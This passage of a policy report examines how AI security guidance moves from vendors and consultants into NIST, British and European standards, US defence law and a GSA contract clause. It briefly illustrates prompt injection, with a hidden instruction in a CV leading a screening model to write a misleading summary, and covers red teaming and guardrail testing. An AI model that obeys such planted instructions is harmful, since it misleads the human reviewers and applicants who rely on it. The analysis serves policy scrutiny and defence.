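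The overlays could have more practical effect than the profile. Federal agencies already have to select controls from SP 800-53, so an AI overlay would fit into their existing work. NIST says the overlays are optional and organisations can use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like. But an overlay would become mandatory for a supplier if a contract cited it, as US defence contracts already do with other NIST guidance.

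Outside documents have a smaller formal role in the overlay. NIST plans to draw on three of its own publications, which cover a taxonomy of attacks, secure software development and the misuse of powerful models. Companies can contribute through a Slack channel, where members can share ideas, comment on working drafts and talk to the NIST staff in charge. This is quicker than a formal comment period and lets an engineer point out a mistake the same day. However, readers of the overlay will probably not know which suggestions came from vendors unless NIST publishes a summary.

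Progress has been slow. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and hoped to release a first public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began that October. In January 2026 it released an annotated outline for predictive AI and asked for initial feedback by mid-February. When NIST updated the project page on 20 October 2026, after the fiscal year had ended, the outline was still the latest draft listed.

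In its October update, NIST renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), under the September executive order on terminology. NIST has not altered documents it had already issued, so the December draft still refers to AI, and anyone searching for all the project's documents needs both sets of terms.

The new name doesn't change any of the controls, but it makes the guidance harder to read. People who work on AI alignment generally use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human abilities. Megas and colleagues deliberately left "AI" undefined and included search engines, decision trees and systems that balance load on a power grid. One of the planned overlays now covers "Predictive SI", which could include a simple statistical model that forecasts how many customers a restaurant will have on Friday.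 From the title, a reader could reasonably expect guidance on controlling superintelligent systems, but NIST is mostly adapting ordinary security controls to the AI that companies use today.

The abbreviation "SI" also clashes with existing usage in the SP 800-53 catalogue, where it has long stood for system and information integrity. That family of controls includes SI-04, on monitoring systems for attacks, which the draft profile cites for several of its detection outcomes. An overlay could now recommend SI controls for SI systems, using "SI" in two different senses.

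## How consultants' work reaches British and European standards

NIST's drafters mostly chose from what companies had already published, but the British government paid companies to write some of the material behind its voluntary AI Cyber Security Code of Practice. An AI security company produced one of the evidence studies, an accountancy and consulting firm helped write another, and a consultant wrote the guide to implementing the Code. ETSI then turned the Code into a European Standard. Officials and committees reviewed the text along the way, but none of the evidence studies tested whether following such advice reduces successful attacks.

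### The evidence studies

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published a draft of the Code in May 2024. The draft built on guidelines that Britain's NCSC had issued with foreign partners six months earlier. DSIT's consultation document, *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, draws on a business survey and three literature reviews that the department had commissioned.

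*Study of Research and Guidance on the Cyber Security of AI*, by Martinez del Rincon, Nowroozi and colleagues for Queen's University Belfast, surveyed the whole field. The accountancy and consulting firm Grant Thornton worked with Manchester Metropolitan University on DSIT's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), which catalogued vulnerabilities. *Cyber Security for AI Recommendations* (2024), by Peter Garraghan, collected advice on defences. Garraghan is a professor at Lancaster University and was also chief executive of Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI.

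| Review | Sources | From outside academic publishing | How the reviewers chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martinez del Rincon and colleagues | 415 | 92: 31 from industry, 41 from standards bodies, 20 from governments | Took papers from leading journals and conferences; left out marketing and investment reports |
| Grant Thornton study for DSIT | 100 | At least 28, on the work of government and industry bodies | Screened for "scope, detail, and rigour" |
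| Garraghan | 67 | 37: 18 from governments, 14 from technology companies, 5 others | Preferred papers with measurements, and ones the author judged important; left out press releases |

The reviewers had clearer tests for academic papers than for grey literature. Garraghan looked for papers with laboratory measurements, but found company documents by searching the web and visiting the sites of firms known to use AI at scale. He excluded press releases for lack of detail, which is not a test of evidence. The Grant Thornton team screened company reports for rigour but didn't define the term in its account of the method.

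Martinez del Rincon and colleagues found that most documents from outside academia relied on literature, observation or expert opinion instead of measurements. The academic papers contained plenty of experiments, but these often gave the attacker unrealistic access to the model, and the reviewers found no evaluation of a defence "in the wild". They recommended that researchers test the proposed frameworks empirically.

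Garraghan found 23 reported incidents or demonstrations against working AI systems, of which fewer than 30% (at most six) were real incidents. Only two of the reports had examined whether a fix worked in a live system. He also found that the main frameworks overlapped heavily and sometimes cited each other, so many of the 45 recommendations he collected came from a few original sources.

In its summary of the research, DSIT wrote that security requirements were evidently essential, "based on the overlapping requirements highlighted by industry and governments". Shared sources make this overlap weaker support than it looks, as with the copied lists of threats to AI agents. DSIT had other grounds for acting, including Garraghan's view that the reported risks justified new recommendations, but its summary left out his warning about shared sources.

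Both companies had something to gain. Garraghan lists security testing as a defence against every type of attack and expects more companies to buy AI security products. However, he cites the NCSC and the G7 for the advice on testing. A study written purely to sell products would also be unlikely to stress how little evidence there was. Mindgard's *Cyber Security for AI Recommendations*, on the company's website, now presents the study as government-commissioned work.

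The Grant Thornton team interviewed five of the firm's clients, in insurance, banking and the media, and sorted them into those that didn't know about AI risks and those that knew but lacked the expertise to manage them. Companies that have the expertise are less likely to hire a consultancy, so this sample can't show how common these problems are. The team acknowledged that its choice of interviewees might have biased the results.

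IFF Research's survey of 350 businesses is better evidence on that point. It found that 47% of companies using or considering AI had no AI-specific security practices, and another 13% were unsure. The figures don't show whether the missing practices would have helped.

### What the consultation changed

DSIT received 123 responses to the draft, 68% of them from organisations. *Government response on AI cyber security* (DSIT, 2025) reports that 80% of those who answered the main question supported a voluntary Code followed by a global standard. Some opponents thought a new standard was unnecessary, while others wanted binding rules immediately. Between 83% and 90% of respondents supported each of the 12 draft principles. Much like OWASP's vote, these figures measure agreement.

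Respondents were less happy with the level of detail. 45% thought the Code was detailed enough to improve security, 32% did not, and 23% didn't know. DSIT called the 45% "a majority" and used it as a reason not to add more detail to the Code. It commissioned a separate guide instead.

The wording also changed a good deal. DSIT added a thirteenth principle, on disposing of data and models, and rewrote many provisions. In the Code, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, although the whole document is voluntary. Several changes made between the draft and the eventual European Standard affect how much protection the text offers:

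| Subject | Draft Code, May 2024 | European Standard, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on a model's outputs | Shall be effective and use "non-AI components and processes" | Designers should make human oversight possible |
| An AI system's permissions | Shall cover only what it needs to function | Same |
| Red teaming | Evaluations should include it or similar testing | Absent from the principle on testing |
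| Staff training material | Shall be reviewed at least every six months | Shall be reviewed regularly |
| Restoring a system to a known good state | Shall be possible | Should be possible |
| Cryptographic hashes, which reveal tampering with a file | Should appear in the documentation | Shall accompany components given to others |

The first row is probably the biggest loss. For the program that scores CVs, a non-AI safeguard could be a few lines of ordinary code that block an invitation unless the candidate holds a required licence. A hidden instruction in the CV can't override that rule, but it could make the model write a glowing summary that misleads a human reviewer. DSIT explains that some respondents had misunderstood the principle and others found it burdensome. At least the limit on permissions survived, which David C, writing for the NCSC, emphasised most.

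Respondents argued that the draft was too prescriptive about red teaming and that no agreed international method existed. This is a fair objection to requiring one particular test. The European Standard still recommends independent testers, but a company can follow that advice by hiring someone to run a fixed list of known attacks.

DSIT describes the comments by theme and doesn't say who asked for which changes, so readers can't tell from its response whether AI vendors, their customers or someone else wanted the non-AI safeguards removed.

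### The guide and its author

DSIT hired the technology firm Kainos to produce the *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which John Sotiropoulos wrote. He works through the Code for four kinds of AI system: a chatbot built on someone else's model, a fraud detector, a commercial language model and an open-access one. He presents his solutions as examples, and companies may meet the Code in other ways.

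Sotiropoulos was a senior security architect at Kainos, which also calls him its head of AI security, and he co-led OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications. He refers readers to the OWASP AI Exchange, MITRE's ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy for complete taxonomies of threats. Three of the 16 documents in the guide's main reference list come from OWASP. OWASP (2025) announced when the guide appeared that its guidelines offered "a supporting foundation" for the government's.

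Hiring him was reasonable because few people knew the subject well enough to write such a guide in a few months, and the OWASP documents are free. Officials from DSIT and the NCSC reviewed every version. *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, a set of NCSC slides, reports that the data protection regulator also provided a technical review. Still, an author who helps run a framework will naturally think of it first. Kainos, which announced its leading role in the guide on its website, also gains a reputation that helps it sell advice.

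DSIT disclosed both Sotiropoulos's job at Kainos and his position at OWASP on the web page for the guide, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, but the credit at the top of the guide mentions only Kainos. ETSI then published its own version, *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), whose introduction begins with Sotiropoulos's opening sentence, including the same grammatical error. The foreword credits only the committee. This is normal for a standards body, but someone who reads only ETSI's version won't learn that a leader of an OWASP project wrote the original.

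Sotiropoulos left out how to check whether a company has met each provision, because standards bodies handle that separately. ETSI has since covered this in another document, TS 104 216. For example, an assessor using it could establish that a company keeps an inventory of its models without learning whether the inventory has ever stopped an attack. In *A review of the UK Government AI security guidance* (2025), the law firm Mishcon de Reya welcomed the guide but warned that an organisation can comply with standards and still have poor security.

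### From the Code to a European Standard

DSIT chose ETSI because its standards are free, its process is usually fast and it "enables industry to have a key role". ETSI published the text as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025, less than three months after the final Code. The guide followed in May.

A European Standard needs wider approval than a specification, so ETSI sent the text to national standards bodies in more than 30 countries. Slovenia's public enquiry on the draft closed on 30 November 2025, and ETSI adopted the standard, EN 304 223, eight days later. That left little time for substantial changes, although the text had already been through a British consultation and an ETSI committee.

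The result is ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards. It is now an established European Standard, though voluntary for companies. In January 2025, DSIT promised to update the British Code and guide to match ETSI's versions.

The standard still contains text left over from the Code. Its definition of end-users says the group exists because "the voluntary Code has placed expectations" on others. A more serious problem is the inherited definition of "affected entities", which covers people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems. DSIT probably meant people who are affected without using the system. Read literally, the definition excludes a job applicant rejected by the CV program, because the rejection affects the applicant directly.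 The wording appeared in DSIT's consultation response and remained in the standard after review by ETSI's committee and the national enquiries.

The references also survived. Garraghan had listed the publications that recommend each practice, and DSIT used his review to add names in brackets under the Code's principles. The principle on documenting data, models and prompts shows what happened next:

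| Document | Sources listed |
|---|---|
| Garraghan, February 2024 | OWASP, World Economic Forum, NCSC, Cisco, Microsoft, Information Commissioner's Office |
| DSIT, draft Code, May 2024 | The same six in the same order |
| ETSI, December 2025 | The same, without Microsoft |

DSIT even copied Garraghan's misspelling of ELSA, a European research network, as "ESLA". ETSI's version corrects it. Between the draft Code and the European Standard, the first 12 principles lost every reference to Microsoft and Deloitte, kept all the others, and gained four to documents from ISO, MITRE, NIST and the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The references that were kept include documents by Google, Cisco, Amazon, OpenAI and Nvidia. The OWASP AI Exchange appears under ten of the 12 principles.

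The references seem to have had little influence on the final wording. DSIT gave the fourth principle a new title and rewrote most of it, yet its sources stayed the same except for Microsoft. The Nvidia source listed beside the principle on keeping an inventory of assets is a software toolkit for adding guardrails to chatbots. ETSI describes the references as signposts to related documents and doesn't require anyone to follow them. They are best read that way, since Garraghan collected them to show who recommends a practice, and many of the recommendations had never been tested outside a laboratory.

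In the announcement, ETSI (2026) quoted the committee's chair, Scott Cadzow, as saying that organisations "can have full confidence" in AI systems that are resilient and secure by design. But the standard itself warns that AI systems will carry a higher risk even after a company applies the controls.

DSIT planned to monitor whether companies adopted the Code and how well it encouraged better security. This could supply some of the missing evidence, especially if DSIT compared incidents at companies that adopted the Code early with incidents at similar companies that hadn't.

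### The OWASP AI Exchange and the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives certain standards a legal effect that EN 304 223 doesn't have. The European Commission asks a standards body to write a standard covering particular requirements of the Act. If the Commission accepts the standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, and it becomes a harmonised standard for the Act. A company that follows it then benefits from a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume the company meets the requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence otherwise.

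The Act treats software for assessing job applicants, such as a program that scores CVs, as high-risk, so the supplier must protect it against attacks that exploit weaknesses specific to AI. With a harmonised standard, the supplier could follow its provisions and rely on the presumption of conformity. Without one, the supplier must interpret the law's general wording and justify its own solution. Harmonised standards are voluntary, but most companies will probably prefer to follow one, so whoever writes the standard has a large influence on what the law means in practice. However, the presumption concerns only legal compliance and doesn't indicate how many attacks will fail.

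The Commission sent its request on AI to CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee JTC 21 is responsible for the work. The committee's draft on cybersecurity is prEN 18282. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) describes EN 304 223 as "positioned to support" the Act's cybersecurity provisions and reports that experts from JTC 21 helped keep the two bodies' work aligned. That support doesn't amount to a presumption of conformity, and the Estonian standards body's catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no EU directive or regulation for EN 304 223.

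Consultants have a more direct route into the AI Act's standard, prEN 18282, through the OWASP AI Exchange, a free online guide to AI security and privacy. Its leader is Rob van der Veer of Software Improvement Group, a Dutch consultancy that assesses software. The Exchange has contributed material to prEN 18282 and to ISO/IEC 27090, an international guidance document on security threats to AI. It is separate from the OWASP Top 10 project that Sotiropoulos helped to lead. The single-document version of the Exchange is more than 140 pages long and describes nine red-teaming tools, with ratings.

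One advantage of this route is that anyone can read the Exchange, whereas draft standards usually circulate only among committee members and finished ISO standards cost money. An engineer who spots a mistake can point it out long before the committee votes. Another advantage is that the committee can rewrite or reject any material from the Exchange.

But EN 304 223 also cites the Exchange under most of its principles, so if the standard recommends the same control as the ISO and AI Act documents, the three recommendations may not be independent. Their agreement is stronger evidence for the control the more closely each committee examined the Exchange's material.

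Work on the standards has been slow. At the end of 2023, Martinez del Rincon and colleagues listed ISO/IEC 27090 as under development and JTC 21's project on weaknesses specific to AI as preliminary. Under the Act as passed in 2024, most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them, largely because the supporting standards were late. Delay gives vendors' frameworks more time to become normal practice, and it gives committees that are behind schedule more reason to accept existing text.

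### Who takes part in the committees

ETSI has more than 900 member organisations, including companies, universities and public bodies. Its account of EN 304 223 lists the kinds of contributors, from government departments to "global industry and academia partners", but not how many came from each. It also mentions feedback from hundreds of organisations, a total that covers both the British Code and the earlier NCSC guidelines. Readers can't tell from this whether vendors outnumbered their customers on the committee.

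Vendors and consultancies are likely to have an advantage in standards work. Taking part means reading drafts and attending meetings for months or years. For a consultancy, this is partly an investment, because clients will later pay for advice from someone who helped write the standard, while a hospital that sends its only security specialist gets no such return.

Standards bodies have good reasons to involve companies. People who have never run an AI system would write provisions that nobody could carry out, and most people who have run one work for companies. Committees also work by consensus, so a firm that proposed a requirement only its own product could meet would face objections from competitors. National bodies, not individual companies, then vote on a European Standard. ETSI argues that this collaboration makes its standards more likely to have high technical quality and be suitable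 for adoption.

These rules protect well against one firm's self-interest but less well against interests that most participants share. Rival security companies may disagree about which monitoring tool is best but agree that customers need monitoring, and consultants of every kind benefit from provisions that call for assessments and documentation.

Counting members by employer would help but would miss some of the overlap. Sotiropoulos and van der Veer could each count as a consultant or as a volunteer for a non-profit. Consultants may also have clients who will have to follow the standard, and those clients wouldn't appear on any list of members.

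## How guidance becomes a condition of purchase

EN 304 223 does not bind any company by itself, but a hospital that buys the CV-scoring program could require the supplier to follow it. Security advice can become a condition of purchase in three main ways.

| Route | Who writes the text | Who must comply | What can follow from failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute and regulation | Legislators set the duty, and a department or regulator fills in the detail | Everyone the law covers | Penalties, or exclusion from public contracts |
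| Contract clause | Usually the buyer, though large suppliers negotiate | The supplier, and often its subcontractors | Suspension, termination or damages |
| Questionnaire or certificate | An association, auditor, insurer or consultancy | Nobody by law, but a supplier may need it to win the sale | A lost sale, no insurance, or a lawsuit over a false answer |

### Section 1513, step by step

The US defence authorisation act for 2026 joins the first two routes. In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), Congress told the Secretary of Defense to write a security framework for AI and then make contractors follow it:

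1. The department writes a framework for the AI it acquires. This covers model weights, training data and even the software that people use to judge whether a model is trustworthy.
2. The framework deals with insider threats, poisoned data, tampering, theft, monitoring and incident reporting. It also includes an evaluation of commercial platforms for continuous monitoring.
3. As far as feasible, the department draws on existing documents, "including the NIST Special Publication 800 series". It builds the framework onto its own programmes, such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks the security of defence contractors.
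4. The most capable AI systems come first, and the strictest rules should give protection similar to that of national security systems.
5. The department changes its procurement rules to "require covered entities to implement the best practices". These entities are companies that develop, deploy, store or host the AI under a defence contract.
6. In setting the rules, the department weighs their benefits against their costs, including the cost of slowing AI development.

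A company can normally ignore a best practice, but once the department has changed its procurement rules, a contractor that ignores one will be in breach of its contract.

The reference to the SP 800 series affects which advice becomes a condition of purchase. The series includes SP 800-53, the catalogue for which NIST is writing AI overlays. It does not include the draft Cyber AI Profile, which cites Databricks so often. The department could still use the profile, because Congress wrote "including", which leaves room for other sources. Because the overlays are unfinished, the series currently offers mostly general cybersecurity guidance.

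Congress ordered the department to evaluate the monitoring platforms on sale, not to buy one, and didn't say how to evaluate them. The department could attack a test system and record which platforms detected the attack, which would produce the kind of evidence that NIST's references mostly lack. Comparing lists of features would produce something like OWASP's product directory.

Section 1513 also calls for metrics of "progress and effectiveness". Counting the contractors that comply is much easier than finding out whether their systems suffer fewer successful attacks, and the department could meet the wording without trying to find out.

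Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI* (2026) predicts that the rules could become de facto standards well beyond defence. The law firm advises contractors, so it gains when they take such rules seriously. Still, a company that sells the same model to the Pentagon and to banks may well find it cheaper to secure the model once.

### Section 1512 and what the department has delivered

Section 1513 mostly concerns contractors, but *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gives the department 180 days to adopt a policy for securing the AI it uses. The policy must address prompt injection, jailbreaks, data leaks and "model serialization attacks", in which someone hides malicious code in the file that stores a model.

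The policy must also provide for "adoption of industry-recognized frameworks". Congress didn't name any, so the department could choose MITRE's ATLAS, OWASP's lists or a vendor's own framework. A framework can become well known because others copy it, so recognition is a weak test of quality.

Congress asked for a review of how effective the department's practices are, with a report due by 31 August 2026. The report must analyse commercial security tools and evaluate how well the department's policies align with industry frameworks. The effectiveness review could show whether the practices reduce harm, which evaluating alignment can't do, just as Databricks' mappings to other standards can't.

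The policy and a status update on section 1513 were due on 16 June. The Washington Examiner's *Binders won’t stop bullets*, apparently an opinion piece, noted that the date for the update had passed. By early December the department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, did not appear to have published the policy, the framework or the August report. It may still have met the deadlines, because the update and the report go to congressional committees and Congress didn't require the department to publish them.

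The framework has no deadline. Crowell & Moring point out that CMMC began with the defence act for 2020 and took until autumn 2025 to finalise. On 13 July 2026, the Pentagon suspended CMMC's second phase, due to start in November, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. That phase would have required many contractors to use outside assessors instead of assessing themselves.

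Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* suggests that one likely reason for the halt was that companies struggled to meet the existing standards. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, reported that by September the department was working through contractors' suggestions for reform. Congress has told the department to attach its AI rules to this programme while the programme's rules are changing.

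Congress may add more requirements. The House Armed Services Committee listed an AI incident and vulnerability reporting programme in its draft of the 2027 act. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that would create reporting duties and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. Incident reports could be more useful than another framework if they recorded which controls the victim had in place.

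### The federal clause for language models

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for agencies across the US government, moved faster. It circulated early drafts of an AI clause at the start of 2026 and a heavily revised one in June. At the end of September it issued the final text as a "class deviation", which contracting officers can use before formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause took effect on 19 October and remains in force until GSA withdraws it or replaces it through formal rulemaking, which will include another round of comments.

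Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, set out what the June draft demanded:

- The government owns the data it puts into the model and the outputs it gets back. The contractor can't train models on them, and automated controls must stop its staff from reading them.
- The contractor gives 30 days' notice before it replaces or materially changes a model. If it finds that a change has weakened the safety guardrails or made the outputs less truthful, it reports this within seven days.
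- The government can run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness and safety, without revealing its benchmarks.
- The model can't refuse to produce an output because of the contractor's discretionary policies, though the government can't use this rule to demand retraining.

The government could suspend a model, or end the contract and charge the contractor for removing the system. The final clause caps those removal costs at 25% of the affected order.

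The rule on refusals is probably the most contentious for alignment. Developers train models to refuse some requests for safety reasons, and an agency could call such a refusal a discretionary policy. Yet the same draft required the contractor to report weaker guardrails as a problem. A contractor could therefore face pressure to loosen a restriction and then have to report doing so.

The reporting duty is useful, but it depends on the contractor's tests. A contractor that never measures how often its guardrail fails after an update won't find anything to report.

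### What the trade associations asked for

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Commenters worried most about being responsible for other companies' models. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of government suppliers, argued in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that most contractors only use or integrate models and can't force a developer to disclose how its model works or to change its standard terms. The association asked for a safe harbour to protect contractors when a developer refuses to cooperate.

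*Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (ACT, 2026) raises other complaints from smaller software companies. GSA had defined a "material change" as any modification that "could affect" trustworthiness, security or operational integrity. ACT replied that almost any software update could do so, and that contractors would have to report hundreds or thousands of changes a day. A contracting officer receiving that many reports would be unlikely to notice an important one.

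Because the comments are public, readers can compare them with the final text, which they can't do for NIST's draft profile:

| Who asked | Request | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement | Leave out AI that contractors use only internally | Leaves it out, with some exceptions |
| Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement | Protect material that a contractor develops independently after winning the contract | Protects it |
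| Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement | Override commercial terms only where they concern data security | Overrides any conflicting commercial terms |
| Nvidia | Make duties follow the government's data | Passes duties only to subcontractors that handle the data |
| ACT | Exempt open-source and open-weight developers that host no service | Exempts fully open models and components from some foreign-control terms, but not models that publish only their weights |
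| Palantir | Withdraw the rule | Took effect in October |

A match doesn't prove that a particular comment caused the change, because several commenters often wanted the same thing. But vendors clearly got much of what they asked for. GSA also made at least one term less favorable to them. The June draft let the government suspend a model until the contractor had fixed its performance, while the final clause allows suspension "at any time".

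The dispute over benchmarks is harder to settle. ACT complained that contractors could lose a contract over a test they had never seen. But if the government published every question, developers could train their models specifically to pass that test. ACT accepted this and asked only for a high-level description of the benchmarks, fixed when the parties sign, and a reasonable time to correct any failure. This seems a good compromise, since a contractor could know, for example, that the government will test for leaks of personal data without knowing the exact prompts.

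ACT also pointed out that the clause could have made systems less secure. The June draft listed "testing" among the tasks that made someone an LLM developer, so an outside researcher who tested a model before release might have taken on a developer's duties. GSA dropped the definition.

The government keeps the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", and some critics are still uneasy. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she didn't know exactly what the phrase means and that different people could understand "ideological content" very differently.

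### Contracts that name a framework

Fox Rothschild's *What GSA’s new draft AI procurement clause could mean* (2026) reports that GSA's March draft clause required "system documentation consistent with NIST AI Risk Management Framework guidelines". NIST wrote that framework as voluntary guidance with no pass mark, so a contracting officer would have had to decide what counted as "consistent".

The June draft took its vocabulary from the same framework. It sorted suppliers into four roles, such as LLM developer and LLM system operator. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that these roles followed NIST's categories. The final clause omits them but keeps some of NIST's vocabulary. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, contractors must pass the terms on to subcontractors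 that carry out AI design, development, deployment, or operation and monitoring, and the clause defines an open component in line with NIST's SP 800-53.

Citing a framework can also make a contract more lenient. ACT wanted GSA to replace absolute wording, such as a ban on foreign components that introduce any security risk, with an approach from another NIST document, the Risk Management Framework. Contractors would then weigh how likely and how serious each risk was. This is more realistic because all software carries some risk, but it lets the supplier make the first judgement about its own product.

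Neither section 1512 nor section 1513 names OWASP. PCI DSS, the security rules that card companies impose on shops by contract, is an older precedent. Earlier versions named OWASP's guide as an example of good practice in secure coding. It is hard to know how many AI contracts name OWASP's LLM list, because private buyers rarely publish their contracts.

### Questionnaires, audits and tests

Private buyers usually start with a questionnaire. The Cloud Security Alliance publishes one for AI, based on its AI Controls Matrix, in which suppliers answer questions about each control and explain how they meet it. They can post the answers in the public registry of the alliance's STAR for AI programme. Suppliers assess themselves at the first level, and a higher level also requires an outside audit against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI.

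Self-assessments and audits provide different kinds of evidence. Suppose the hospital asks whether the CV-scoring program filters its inputs for prompt injection. In a self-assessment, the supplier ticks "yes". An auditor might check the settings and a sample of logs, and confirm that the filter was running all year. Neither has sent the program a CV with a hidden instruction to test whether the filter catches it.

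Audit language makes it easy to confuse running a control with stopping attacks. In a SOC 2 report, a common type of security audit, an accountant may conclude that controls "operated effectively", which means that the company ran them as it had described over the audit period. A filter that runs every day but misses most attacks could still pass if the company had promised only a filter.

AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents, goes further by combining an audit with technical tests that outsiders repeat during the year. The company behind it, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, also arranges insurance for agents. It has an interest in selling certificates, but the insurers who pay claims lose money if certified agents keep failing. If the insurers published claims for certified and uncertified agents, and described how the insured companies differed, buyers would have rare evidence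 from actual use.

The buyer still needs to know which attacks the testers used. In NIST's agent tests, new attacks succeeded far more often than existing ones, so a certificate based on the existing attacks would have been misleadingly reassuring.

Some services score products against OWASP's list of LLM risks. Testing tools such as Promptfoo can sort their attacks under the list's headings, which gives the buyer a readable report. But a tester can't check every entry by sending prompts. For example, someone has to look at a supplier's records to learn whether it took a model from an unsafe source. Scores also need an edition number, because the 2026 edition changed the order of the entries.

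### Insurers and false statements

Insurers already ask applicants about ordinary security controls, and an applicant can lose its cover over a wrong answer. In 2022 Travelers asked a US court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The company had stated that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Travelers said the company protected only its firewall this way, and the two sides agreed to cancel the policy.

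Some insurers may decline to cover AI risks. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A company whose policy includes them may have to buy separate cover and accept whatever controls the insurer requires.

Under the False Claims Act, the US government can recover three times its losses, plus penalties, from a contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for payment. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. A whistleblower who brings the case can receive a share of the money.

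The case of the defence contractor MORSECORP shows how contracts can make NIST's guidance enforceable. Defence contracts require many suppliers to follow SP 800-171, NIST's guidance on protecting sensitive information, and to report a score for how much of it they have put in place. In January 2021 MORSECORP reported 104 out of a possible 110. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that the correct score was −142, but it didn't update the figure until June 2023, after a government subpoena. In 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million.

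In such a case, the government needs to show only that the contractor knowingly made a false statement that mattered to the government's decision to pay. It doesn't have to show that anyone broke in, or that the missing controls would have kept an attacker out. NIST's advice had become a set of factual claims by the contractor, and anyone at the company who knew the real score had a reason to report it.

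GSA's clause could have a similar effect, because contractors can show compliance partly through subcontractors' attestations. As Letson and colleagues warned about the June draft, this relies heavily on other companies' statements being accurate and complete. A contractor that passes on an attestation it has good reason to doubt could face serious legal risk.

This liability probably makes answers about controls more honest. It may also lead suppliers to prefer controls that are easy to prove. A lawyer will approve "we filter inputs" but may strike out "our filter blocks 95% of adaptive attacks", although the buyer would learn far more from the second statement.

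### Why buyers still gain from a shared checklist

Suppose an AI supplier has 200 customers, and each sends its own questionnaire once a year that takes ten hours to complete. The supplier spends 2,000 hours a year answering them, and its customers ultimately pay for that time. If a shared questionnaire took 40 hours and satisfied three quarters of the customers, the total would fall to 540 hours. Some of the time saved could go into fixing the product.

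A small hospital gains the most from a ready-made questionnaire, because it may have nobody who could write a good one. It can also compare suppliers that have answered the same questions, and it has written answers to rely on if something goes wrong.

A checklist is also fairly good at finding suppliers that have done nothing, which is useful because IFF Research found that many British businesses using or considering AI had no AI-specific security practices. A checklist is much less useful for choosing between two suppliers that both answer "yes" to everything. If all buyers use the same list, suppliers will tend to neglect whatever it leaves out.

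The hospital can deal with some of this by adding its own questions about what the program could do if an applicant's hidden instruction succeeded and how the filter performed in an adaptive test.

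## Password expiry and zero trust, two earlier cases in cybersecurity

Buyers and auditors were copying untested security advice into contracts long before AI. One example is the rule that people must change their passwords regularly, which had been official policy for 25 years before researchers tested it properly and found that it worked poorly. Another is "zero trust", a way of designing networks that an analyst firm named in 2010 and the US government made compulsory for its agencies in 2022. The argument for it is good, but there is still little direct evidence of how much harm it prevents.

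### Why passwords began to expire

Brand and Makey (1985) gave the basic reasoning for password expiry in *Department of Defense Password Management Guideline*. The longer a password is in use, the more likely it is that someone has learned it without its owner noticing, and changing it ends that person's access. They recommended a maximum lifetime of one year, or less where there was a known threat.

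A month later the US government adopted the same limit in a federal standard, the National Bureau of Standards' *Password Usage* (1985). The bureau, which later became NIST, told agencies to write the technical features they wanted into their procurement documents. The standard's argument for expiry was that the continuing risk from an old password falls to zero if the new one is "totally independent" of it.

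That is true, but only when the condition is met. Brand and Makey's approach would have met it, because they wanted the computer to generate each new password. The bureau also let people choose their own, "at random, if possible", and suggested that the system check only that the new password differed from the last one. Someone could change "Spring1!" to "Spring2!" and comply. Neither document supported its advice on password lifetimes with data on how people choose replacements.

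The interval then got shorter. By November 1999 the US Department of Energy (1999) required a change at least every six months. A US defence audit control, reproduced by STIG Viewer, sets the limit at 90 days. It also requires at least four characters to differ from the previous password, presumably because users were making only small changes to their old ones.

### NIST's guidance and its thin data

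Bill Burr, a manager at NIST, wrote the best-known password advice in 2003. NIST published it in June 2004 as an appendix to its guidance on logging in to government services. *The Man Who Wrote Those Password Rules Has a New Tip* (2017), a repost of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that Burr asked to see real passwords from NIST's network, but the administrators refused, and he relied heavily on a white paper from the mid-1980s. The Week's *The man responsible for most of your password headaches was wrong* adds that he was under pressure to finish.

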